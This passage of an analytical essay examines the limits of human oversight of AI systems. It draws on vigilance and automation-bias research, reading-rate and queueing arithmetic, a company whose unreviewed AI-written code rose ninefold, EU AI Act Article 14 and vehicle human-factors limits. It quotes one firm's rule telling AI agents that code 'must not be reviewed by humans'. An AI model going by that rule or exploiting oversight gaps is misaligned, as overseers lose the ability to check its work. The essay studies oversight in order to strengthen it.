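- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A hospital robot meets this condition if it gives way to a patient on crutches when the staff would want it to. It fails if it gives way only to objects above a certain size.
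- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and also recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but he has little control if he knows nothing about what triggers it. A well-designed system might meet both conditions even if nobody is watching when it acts.

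Tracing explains what was wrong with the arrangement in the Uber car. Some engineers presumably understood what the software could miss, but the driver was the one expected to answer for a crash. Companies often divide knowledge and blame like this, while the tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and answer for it. The condition leaves open how much that person must understand. Whether a supervisor can be that person depends largely on how long she can pay attention, how readily she will disagree with a machine, and how fast she can read.

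### Attention and automation bias

Norman Mackworth published the classic study of long monitoring in 1948. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, so Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

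People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Supervisors may therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

A second problem is automation bias. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. The better system made them put in less effort, and this loss outweighed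 the gain in accuracy.

But people do not always defer to machines. In another study that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's was different. People also seem slow to adjust to how accurate a system is. Participants in a third study agreed with a model 81% of the time when researchers said it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they said it was 60% accurate.

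Making people accountable seems to reduce automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. This is a good reason to name a responsible supervisor, but even a conscientious supervisor can be given more than she can read.

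### How many agents one person can read

Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies of reading speed in 2019 and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At 240, a supervisor who never paused would read 14,400 words an hour. If she spends a fraction $f$ of her time reading, and each AI agent writes $w$ words an hour, the number of agents she can follow is

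$$N = \frac{14{,}400\,f}{w}$$

| Words per agent per hour | Agents, if she only reads | Agents, if she reads half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 135,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The last column is more realistic, because she also has to think, look things up and reply. Even that is probably too optimistic for computer code, which most people read more slowly than prose. The bottom row is roughly what a language model would write if it produced 50 tokens a second without stopping, at three-quarters of a word per token. More than nine people would have to read continuously to keep up with one such agent.

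A supervisor could read summaries written by another program. If each summary were a hundredth the length of the agent's text, she could follow about five of the fastest agents while spending half her time reading. She would then depend on the summariser to include anything she would object to.

Keeping up on average is also not enough if she has to intervene in time. Suppose that agents ask for her decision at random moments, and that she takes five minutes on average, sometimes much more and sometimes much less. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before she looks at a request as

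$$W = 5 \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \text{ minutes}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of her time that requests take up. If they take up half of it, an agent waits five minutes. At 80% the wait is 20 minutes, and at 90% it is 45. A supervisor who is busy nine-tenths of the time looks efficient, but she will often be too late to prevent harm that happens within half an hour. Her employer could make the agents stop until she answers, in which case the system runs at her speed. It could also let urgent requests jump the queue, if something can reliably tell which requests are urgent.

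### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have already met this problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

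The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average developer made 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. On average, each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

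| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total had tripled, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and were already using all of it. A more benign possibility is that the automated reviewers dealt with small faults that people used to comment on.

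The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers undid did not rise, and they were not especially likely to fix a bug soon after adopting an AI-written change. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, so others may see smaller effects. But the loss of human review is a problem for accountability even if the code is sound. If something fails a year later, the person who approved it may be unable to explain why it looked right.

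*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also finds that developers connect AI-written code with heavier review work, fatigue, and reviews that are shallow or skipped. The study quotes a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans."

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether people at an AI company understand its work. The auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, in a meeting like a doctoral oral exam. Different people could answer different questions, but somebody would have to understand each important part of the design, code and process. If nobody could explain one of those parts, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until somebody could.

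The auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction $p$ of all pieces of work would fail an audit, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure with 99% probability. When one in twenty would fail, reaching the same probability takes 90 audits. A modest sample can therefore reveal that a company has widely lost track of its own work, and can make a team answer for how it works. But sampling will usually miss any particular bad change, so it does not enable anyone to stop each mistake. The proposal favours slower development, and nobody has yet tried it at a leading AI company.

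### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
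- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's rules on disclosure already apply, but lawmakers have postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Under an amending law that took effect in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

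The article comes close to writing human limits into law, but it does not specify how much a supervisor must understand, as Bodkin and colleagues note, or how many decisions she may oversee in an hour. A company could give one person a stop button for a thousand agents and claim to comply. Its case would be weak because the article requires oversight to be effective, but an inspector would have no numerical limit to enforce.

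Requiring supervisors to stay aware of automation bias is probably not enough. In a 2000 study using simulated flight tasks (*Automation Bias and Errors*), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but did not help them notice problems the machine had failed to report. Noticing such problems is a large part of a supervisor's job.

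The same experiment raises doubts about Article 14's two-person rule. For most systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's study, teams of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Those teams worked together, so separate checks might do better, but not if both people start by looking at the machine's answer.

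### Oversight that exists only on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argues that requiring oversight anyway does harm because it makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. Elish describes the same shift of blame after accidents.

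At the software company, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, both before and after the target. A policy that required only human approval would count all of these as overseen, regardless of how long the reviewer had spent on each one.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public would review both the justification and the evidence before the agency could go ahead. This would shift responsibility from the front-line worker to the institution. It could also lead to slower systems or smaller caseloads if tests showed that these made oversight work. His argument means that a company or agency should have to prove that a supervisor can cope before relying on her, though he does not claim that human oversight is always useless.

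### Whether good outcomes are enough

Some philosophers think this concern with supervisors is misplaced. London argued that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors are justified in believing an opaque program as long as it is reliable, where reliability depends on expert judgement as well as test scores. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can detect discrimination from a program's results without understanding how it works.

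Buijsman replies on their own terms that patients and applicants are affected by final decisions, and that in high-stakes work a person usually makes the decision using the program's output. The studies of recruiters and hotel reviews show that an accurate program can fail to improve those decisions, or make them worse. Organisations also improve by correcting mistakes, which is harder when nobody knows why a mistake happened. An applicant who thinks a decision rested on bad reasoning cannot challenge that reasoning if nobody can tell him what it was.

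This is a good argument against judging a program by its accuracy alone, but a weaker argument for explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people the usual automatic explanations, such as a list of the factors that counted most, has improved their decisions little or not at all. He thinks this is because current methods don't really make the programs understandable. That may be true, but it means the benefit of proper explanations is still mostly a prediction. He cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task did reduce over-reliance. He also accepts that if an opaque program leads to better final results despite these problems, there is no case against it based on outcomes.

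His practical proposal is more convincing. Designers should stop asking people to check a machine's answer and give the machine a different job. He describes three examples:

- A program for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce a doctor's uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from tests she understands.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could flag it for follow-up. Normally two radiologists do this.
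- A health insurer lets a program approve straightforward claims. The rest go to employees who assess them without any help from AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

In each case somebody can explain the decision that a patient or customer is most likely to dispute. The insurer's system also fits the limits of its staff, because each employee sees fewer claims and has a reason to look at them carefully. The design works because approving a claim seldom hurts the person who made it. It would not transfer easily to bail, where both releasing and detaining a defendant can do serious harm. The sepsis program still influences the diagnosis because it determines what the doctor looks at, and Buijsman grants that the doctor must remain skilled enough to tell when it has suggested the wrong test.

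If only outcomes matter, and a program does better without a supervisor, then the institution that chose the program should answer for the program's error rate. In reply, Buijsman favours giving people fewer decisions and letting them make those decisions themselves.

### Holding the company liable

The law could also make the developer or the organisation using the system, rather than the supervisor, pay for any harm. The Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot's false information did this. No employee had read the message before the customer did, and the tribunal did not need to find an employee at fault. A revised European directive, which national laws must put into effect by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for injury or damage caused by a defect, even if the maker was not careless. A court may presume the defect if the claim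 is too technically complex for the victim to prove.

This kind of liability fills much of Matthias's gap, because it applies even if nobody foresaw the particular mistake. It also puts pressure on the people who can change the system. A developer who has to pay for accidents can decide whether slower agents or more supervisors would be cheaper.

Accountability works less well when nobody can say whose mistake it was. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who instructs AI agents to do market research, build a prototype and pitch to investors, then leaves them to work alone. If an agent copies another company's invention or misleads an investor, the injured party cannot sue the agent, because it has no legal personality. Kolt thinks it would also be difficult to hold the founder liable for what the agents did on their own. The European product liability directive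 would not help much either. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person who unfairly lost a job or a loan would need to rely on another law.

Accountability includes explaining the decision as well as paying compensation. A company with good insurance could settle every claim and never find out why its system failed. Courts can sometimes force an explanation, but only if somebody kept the records and can understand them.

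Liability is probably enough for a delayed parcel or a wrong refund, and slowing the system to a supervisor's reading speed would waste most of its value. But liability is a poor remedy for a mistaken prison sentence or missile warning, because money cannot undo the harm. Michie and Johnston's officer needs time to question the report before anyone acts on it, and if the system cannot allow that time, the decision should not depend on the system.

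## Turning psychological findings into design specifications

Researchers can measure how long a person needs to respond to a machine, and vehicle regulators have used such measurements in rules for carmakers. One set of rules limits how long a screen may draw a driver's eyes from the road. Another sets how long a self-driving car must wait for someone to take the wheel. Both limits have critics, and anyone who writes a similar limit for an AI system will probably face the same objections.

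### Two seconds and twelve seconds

In 2013 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued voluntary guidelines for the screens and controls built into cars. NHTSA (2013) recommended that drivers be able to finish any task on them with glances of two seconds or less, looking away from the road for no more than twelve seconds in total. Tasks that take longer should be blocked while the car is moving. In a study that the U.S. Department of Transportation announced with the guidelines, text messaging took drivers' eyes off the road for an average of 23.3 seconds.

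The two-second limit on looking away from the road comes from recordings of ordinary driving in about 100 cars. Looking away for up to two seconds had little effect on the risk of a crash or near-crash, but the risk rose quickly after that.

There was no agreed limit on total distraction, so the agency borrowed a method from the carmakers' guidelines. It picked a distraction that society already accepts, tuning a car radio by hand, and measured how long drivers looked away from the road while doing it. In a driving simulator, 90 people tuned a Toyota Prius radio while following another car. On the first attempt, 85% of them looked away for a total of 11.97 seconds or less. On a test track, where 43 people aged 45 to 65 tuned the radios of five models, the corresponding figure was 12.1 seconds.

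The carmakers had used the same idea and arrived at 20 seconds. Their data, from the 1980s, did not include total times, so they multiplied the 85th-percentile glance length, about 2 seconds, by the 85th-percentile number of glances per driver, about 10. The agency objected that few drivers take both unusually long glances and unusually many, since someone who looks for longer may need to look less often. It estimated the total from the same data in three better ways, and the estimates averaged 12.3 seconds.

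To test a new device, the agency uses 24 drivers who have never operated it, six from each of four age groups and half of them women. They practise until they feel comfortable, then do the task once in a simulator while following a car at 50 miles an hour. At least 21 of the 24 must look away from the road for no more than 12 seconds in total. At least 21 must average no more than 2 seconds per glance, and at least 21 must have no more than about 15% of their glances last longer than 2 seconds.

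Carmakers complained that the agency had not shown that a twelve-second limit would prevent more crashes than a twenty-second one. Safety campaigners wanted the eight-second limit that Japanese carmakers use. The agency replied that the Japanese figure applies to the average driver and is equivalent to about 10.5 seconds under the agency's own method.

Young, in *Need for Revised Total Eyes-Off-Road Criterion in the NHTSA Distraction Guidelines*, checked the track data and found that four of the nine radio-tuning tasks behind the limit would fail it. The agency had pooled all the results, and 72% of the pooled trials came from the two newest models, whose radios were quicker to tune. Young also pointed out that a task close to the limit passes or fails by luck, depending on which drivers turn up. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least 21 of 24 drivers meet any one of the three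 criteria:

| Share of all drivers who could meet it | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 97% |

The agency wanted a limit that 85% of drivers could meet, but a task that exactly 85% can do in time would pass the test only half the time. A carmaker could keep repeating the test until the task passed.

Young also doubts that total time looking away predicts crashes. He cites an analysis of recorded rear-end crashes by Trent Victor and others, which found that the risk came from a long glance away just as the car in front braked and had little to do with total time. The two-second limit therefore has better support than the twelve-second one. A separate NHTSA report on the radio-tuning experiments suggested a stricter limit of 1.3 seconds per glance.

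A limit can do harm even if it is set at the right number. Young warns that drivers who cannot use the car's screen may pick up a phone, which nobody designed for use while driving. Consumer Reports (2026) makes the same point and adds that drivers often pace themselves and break a task into parts, which a fixed limit on total time does not account for. Office workers given a slow, carefully limited AI system might similarly paste their work into an unapproved chatbot.

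### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When such a car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it warns the driver to take over and must keep driving while it waits. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car stops itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the first warning before it begins to stop, unless there is a serious failure.

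The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Any film or game on the car's own screen switches off as soon as the car issues the request.

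These rules make the car allow time for a slow human to respond. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and it needs another 160 metres to stop even at the hardest braking the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. It must therefore signal the driver to take over more than half a kilometre before the motorway ends.

The ten seconds are hard to link to a particular experiment, but some of the earlier discussion is public on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. According to its *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015), Japanese researchers showed a UN working group the results of a simulator study of drivers taking back the steering. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the group agreed on 4 seconds for normal conditions under an earlier set of steering rules, and that Sweden doubted the numbers, the Netherlands thought they might be too low,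 and the carmakers' representative said 4 seconds should be enough. In the Japanese study, the drivers' other activities did not switch off when the warning came, so the results may not apply to cars that switch them off.

Research on takeover times has also tended to report how long the typical driver takes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, complained that designers had moved from accommodating everyone to using only mean or median times. In their study, drivers who were in no danger took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Claims Journal (2017). Ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest of them. But nobody had told these drivers to hurry, so the slowest may not have needed the full 25.7 seconds. A slow driver is also fairly safe under the UN rules, because the car stops by itself.

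Deciding when a driver has taken over is also a problem. Most studies measure the time until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button, although a driver can do any of these before understanding the traffic. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found no standard set, which makes it hard to combine results from different studies.

### The parts of a specification

A specification needs a quantity, a limit, a population and a test. The driving rules suggest that it should also state the conditions under which the limit applies.

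| Part | In-car screens | Self-driving on motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time looking away from the road | Time from the request until the car may begin to stop |
| Limit | At most 2 seconds a glance and 12 in total | At least 10 seconds |
| Population | Licensed drivers aged 18 and over, new to the device | A driver in the seat, belted and recently responsive |
| Conditions | After practice, on a straight simulated road at 50 miles an hour | Motorways, up to 130 km/h, with no serious failure |
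| Test | 21 of 24 drivers succeed | The maker demonstrates the car's behaviour to inspectors |

Testing a car screen requires 24 drivers for every new task. Under the motorway rule, regulators rely on existing research on people, so an inspector only has to time the car. The second kind of test would be much cheaper for an AI developer who releases a new model every few months, but its value depends on the quality of the original research and on whether that research applies to the new model.

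The radio method could also be used to set limits for supervising AI systems. Nobody knows how many of an AI system's errors a supervisor can acceptably miss. A hospital could measure what share of mistakes its senior doctors miss when they check a junior colleague's reports, and require them to miss no larger a share when they check a machine's. Such a limit is easy to defend because people already accept the task it is based on. It could still be a bad limit, because they may have accepted that task without knowing how often it goes wrong.

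### Which users a limit should serve

Suppose researchers have measured how many rules people can follow in an explanation, and have found a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. (These figures are invented.) If the results follow a normal curve, a designer can work out how many users each limit would serve:

| Rules in the explanation | Users who can follow it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 84% |
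| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 16% |

A limit set at the mean fails half of the users. With a mean of 4 rules and a standard deviation of 1, a limit that serves 95% of users is 4 − 1.645 × 1 = 2.36, which rounds down to two rules per explanation. Similarly, in the radio experiments, drivers in the Prius looked away for 8.8 seconds on average, so a limit of 8.8 seconds would have ruled out radio tuning for many of them.

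A designer setting a time allowance, such as the ten seconds before a car stops, has to account for slow users, who need more time.

The share of users a limit should serve depends on what happens to the people it leaves out, so psychological findings alone can't determine it. If the system can safely wait for an answer, 85% may be enough. If harm would be immediate, a designer might insist on 99%, which in the invented example allows only one rule (4 − 2.33 = 1.67, rounded down).

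Estimating the extremes of a population takes more participants than estimating its middle. With 24 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 2.36 would run from about 1.7 to 3.0, so the researchers could not tell whether to allow one rule, two or possibly three. With 200 participants, it would run from 2.1 to 2.6, and they could settle on two.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

AI systems often lack a suitable quantity on which to set a limit. Researchers commonly ask people whether an explanation was clear, or test whether they can predict what the model will do. In the experiment with New York apartments, the people who could best predict the model's output were worse at noticing its large mistakes. A limit based on prediction could therefore leave a supervisor less able to catch such mistakes.

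Researchers could use a two-stage study to find out which short tests of understanding are worth including in a specification. First, participants take several of these tests, which might ask them to rate the system's explanation, predict some outputs, and say in their own words why the system reached an answer. Then they supervise the system on realistic work in which the researchers have planted errors. A test is worth including only if people who do well on it also catch more of the errors.

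A supervisor could catch every error by rejecting everything, so the researchers need a score that allows for this. Psychologists use

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, $F$ is the share of right ones she rejects, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones scores 1.37. Someone who rejects 60% and 5% scores 1.90. The first catches more errors because she rejects more of everything, but the second is better at telling right from wrong.

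The planted errors should be as rare as real ones, since people miss a larger share of rare targets. The study therefore needs a large number of checks. If one output in a hundred is wrong, 100 supervisors who check 500 outputs each will see only 500 errors in total, or about five each. The total is enough to compare two versions of a display, but five errors are too few to judge any one supervisor.

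*Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a face recognition study by Mueller and others in which people used a program to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Although they knew the program was very accurate, they often overruled it and improved only a little. When the program gave only a verdict, they became more inclined to answer "match" and too confident in hard cases. Showing the program's similarity score reduced both problems. If this result holds for other tasks, a specification could require a score instead of a verdict alone.

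### Different people at different times of day

A limit measured on one group can be badly wrong for another. Suppose novices could follow 3 rules on average and experts 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. To serve at least 95% of each group, the limit would have to be one rule for novices and four for experts. Testing a mixed group would give a limit of one rule, which would frustrate the experts, and the pooled result wouldn't show why.

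Researchers need to recruit enough people from each group to estimate a separate limit for each. Testing six drivers in each of four age groups includes older people but provides little information about them specifically. Comparing countries is harder because a translated explanation may be longer or use less familiar words. Researchers could have local experts write explanations of the same decisions in each language, plant the same errors in them, and check that the relative difficulty of spotting each error is similar across countries. If an error is relatively easy to spot in Japan but relatively hard in Brazil, the test may be measuring something other than understanding.

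A person's performance also changes over time. Drivers who tuned the Prius radio several times got slightly quicker (the 85th percentile across all attempts was 11.1 seconds, against nearly 12 on the first). Supervisors may improve far more over months of work, but they also get tired within a shift. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing each supervisor in the first and last hour of a shift, in random order on different days, and repeating the tests after one month and after six. The limit for a hospital would have to hold in the last hour of a night shift, because the system will still be making decisions then.

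### Several limits at once

A system has to stay within all of a supervisor's limits at once. Suppose it has four limits, on the number of rules, the rate of alarms, the speed of text and the faintest signal, and each suits 95% of users. If the four abilities are unrelated, only 81% of users can manage everything (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the same people struggle with all four, the figure could be as high as 95%. A designer can find the actual figure only by testing all four abilities in the same people. The carmakers made the opposite mistake when they combined two separate percentiles and got a limit that was too loose.

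The limits may also affect one another. Someone who can follow three rules in a quiet office may manage only one while an alarm sounds. Researchers usually test for this with a factorial experiment, which varies all the loads together. Four loads at three levels each give 81 combinations, but researchers can test a well-chosen fraction if they assume that the more complicated interactions are small.

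### A unit for social limits

Designers can count seconds and rules, but they have no agreed unit for how easily a machine's manner misleads people. Dragan and Srinivasa's limit of 40 for a robot's movements depends on how they chose to score a path. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as a change in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, which does not show whether the change was for the worse.

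Hsiao suggests that people who expect a system to be like a person may feel safer with it than they should, and that learning how it differs from people can correct this. Researchers could measure such mistaken expectations by asking users how likely the system is to, for example, keep a secret or admit that it does not know something, and comparing their answers with what it does. If users expect a companion program to admit ignorance 90% of the time and it does so 60% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. A developer could then randomly give some users a version with a friendlier voice or a human name and see whether the gap grows.

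This would be a workable unit, but only for mistaken beliefs. It would not cover someone who knows exactly what a chatbot is and still cannot stop talking to it. Researchers would also have to show that a larger gap leads to more harm, as the road-safety agency could for long glances.

### Calls for social scientists and better human data

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for this kind of research in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that developers planning to train AI systems on human judgements could not know whether this would work without studying the people who judge. They were particularly interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Because the AI systems of the time could not argue well, Irving and Askell proposed having people debate instead, with debaters who knew the subject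 and a judge who did not.

Several groups later ran such experiments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others found that reading a short argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. Julian Michael and others had more success in 2023 with longer debates. Their judges could not see the whole text and were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

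These studies tested the right thing, because in each debate somebody was defending an error and the judge had to catch it. However, the answers were all in a written text that debaters could quote to prove a point, and many real disputes have no such text. None of the studies identified a limit, such as the length at which judges lose track of a debate. Bundy and colleagues were still calling for experiments on human constraints four years after Irving and Askell's paper.

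Many tests of AI systems make little use of people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined nine benchmarks for abilities such as moral judgement and recognising irony, each with one official answer per question. They gave 30 questions from each benchmark to a total of 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When deciding whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is labelled unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

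Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so official answers to factual questions may be much better. But a specification for human limits concerns questions on which people vary, and an average would hide the people at the extremes whom a limit has to serve. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from enough people to show this variation, and in their own study they also asked each person how sure they were.

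To compare what people and models rely on in a picture, researchers track people's eyes and compute a map of the pixels that influenced the model. Hsiao points out that different ways of computing the map give different results, so researchers should first confirm that changing the highlighted pixels changes the model's answer. She describes a study by Qi and others in which some people concentrated on a few telling features while others explored the whole picture, and the model resembled the explorers more. Anyone writing a requirement that a model "look where people look" would therefore have to specify which group of people it should match.

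### Whether a model could stand in for people

These studies need many participants, so a program that behaved like people would save a lot of money. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama, a language model, on records of more than 60,000 people making over 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Its predictions also stayed accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

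Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists tested whether Centaur shares human limits and reported that it could repeat back 256 digits, while people manage about seven. This is the most damaging result for a designer, because a model can predict people's choices well and still lack the limit she wants to measure. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions for a task or replaced them with misleading ones, and on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychological models did. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, which it could use without understanding the task.

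Simulated people also tend to be too alike. James Bisbee and others reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's answers to opinion surveys came close to the public's average but varied less than real people's answers. In the invented example, suppose a simulation got the mean of 4 right but gave a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The limit for 95% of users would be 3.18, so the designer would allow three rules. About 16% of real users would be unable to follow them, more than three times the 5% she intended.

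Newer models may do better on each of these points, but the only way to find out is to compare them with people on the task in question. The people in Centaur's training data were also mostly making choices in laboratory games, and few if any were supervising an AI system late at night. Simulated participants seem most useful for pilot work, such as choosing which of 81 combinations of loads to test with real people, and should not be used to set the final limit.

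### Revising a limit as people learn

A limit set for beginners will eventually waste the time of experienced users, but experience alone does not guarantee improvement. Hsiao describes a study of elite chess players by Bilalić and others. Young players improved faster after strong chess programs became available in the 1990s, but the far stronger programs of the 2010s have not yet brought a similar gain. Hsiao thinks the newer programs may be too hard to understand. Grandmasters who studied selected examples of AlphaZero's ideas learned from them, which suggests that teaching can raise a limit when exposure alone does not.

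A regulator could let the limit rise with each person's ability. Suppose a system occasionally plants an error in the work a supervisor is checking and tells her afterwards. After she catches three in a row, it gives her slightly more complex cases, and after any miss it gives her simpler ones. Psychologists call this a staircase and use it to find a threshold without measuring the whole psychometric function. The difficulty settles at the level where she is as likely as not to catch three in a row. If she catches each error with probability $p$, then $p^3 = 0.5$, so $p$ is about 79%. Requiring more catches in a row would hold her to a higher standard. Consumer Reports has suggested that the road-safety agency study adaptive limits for drivers, though it did not propose this method.

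The staircase should depend on errors caught, never on speed or agreement with the system. Supervisors work faster and agree with a machine more often once they trust it, so those measures can't distinguish trust from understanding. Someone other than the supervisor's employer should run the tests, because the employer saves money whenever the limit goes up.

A new version of the system may make different mistakes from the old one, so a supervisor's practice with the old mistakes could help little or even mislead her. After a major update, supervisors should go back to the beginners' limit until they have shown they can catch the new version's errors. If a developer updates a model every month, its supervisors may never get beyond that limit.
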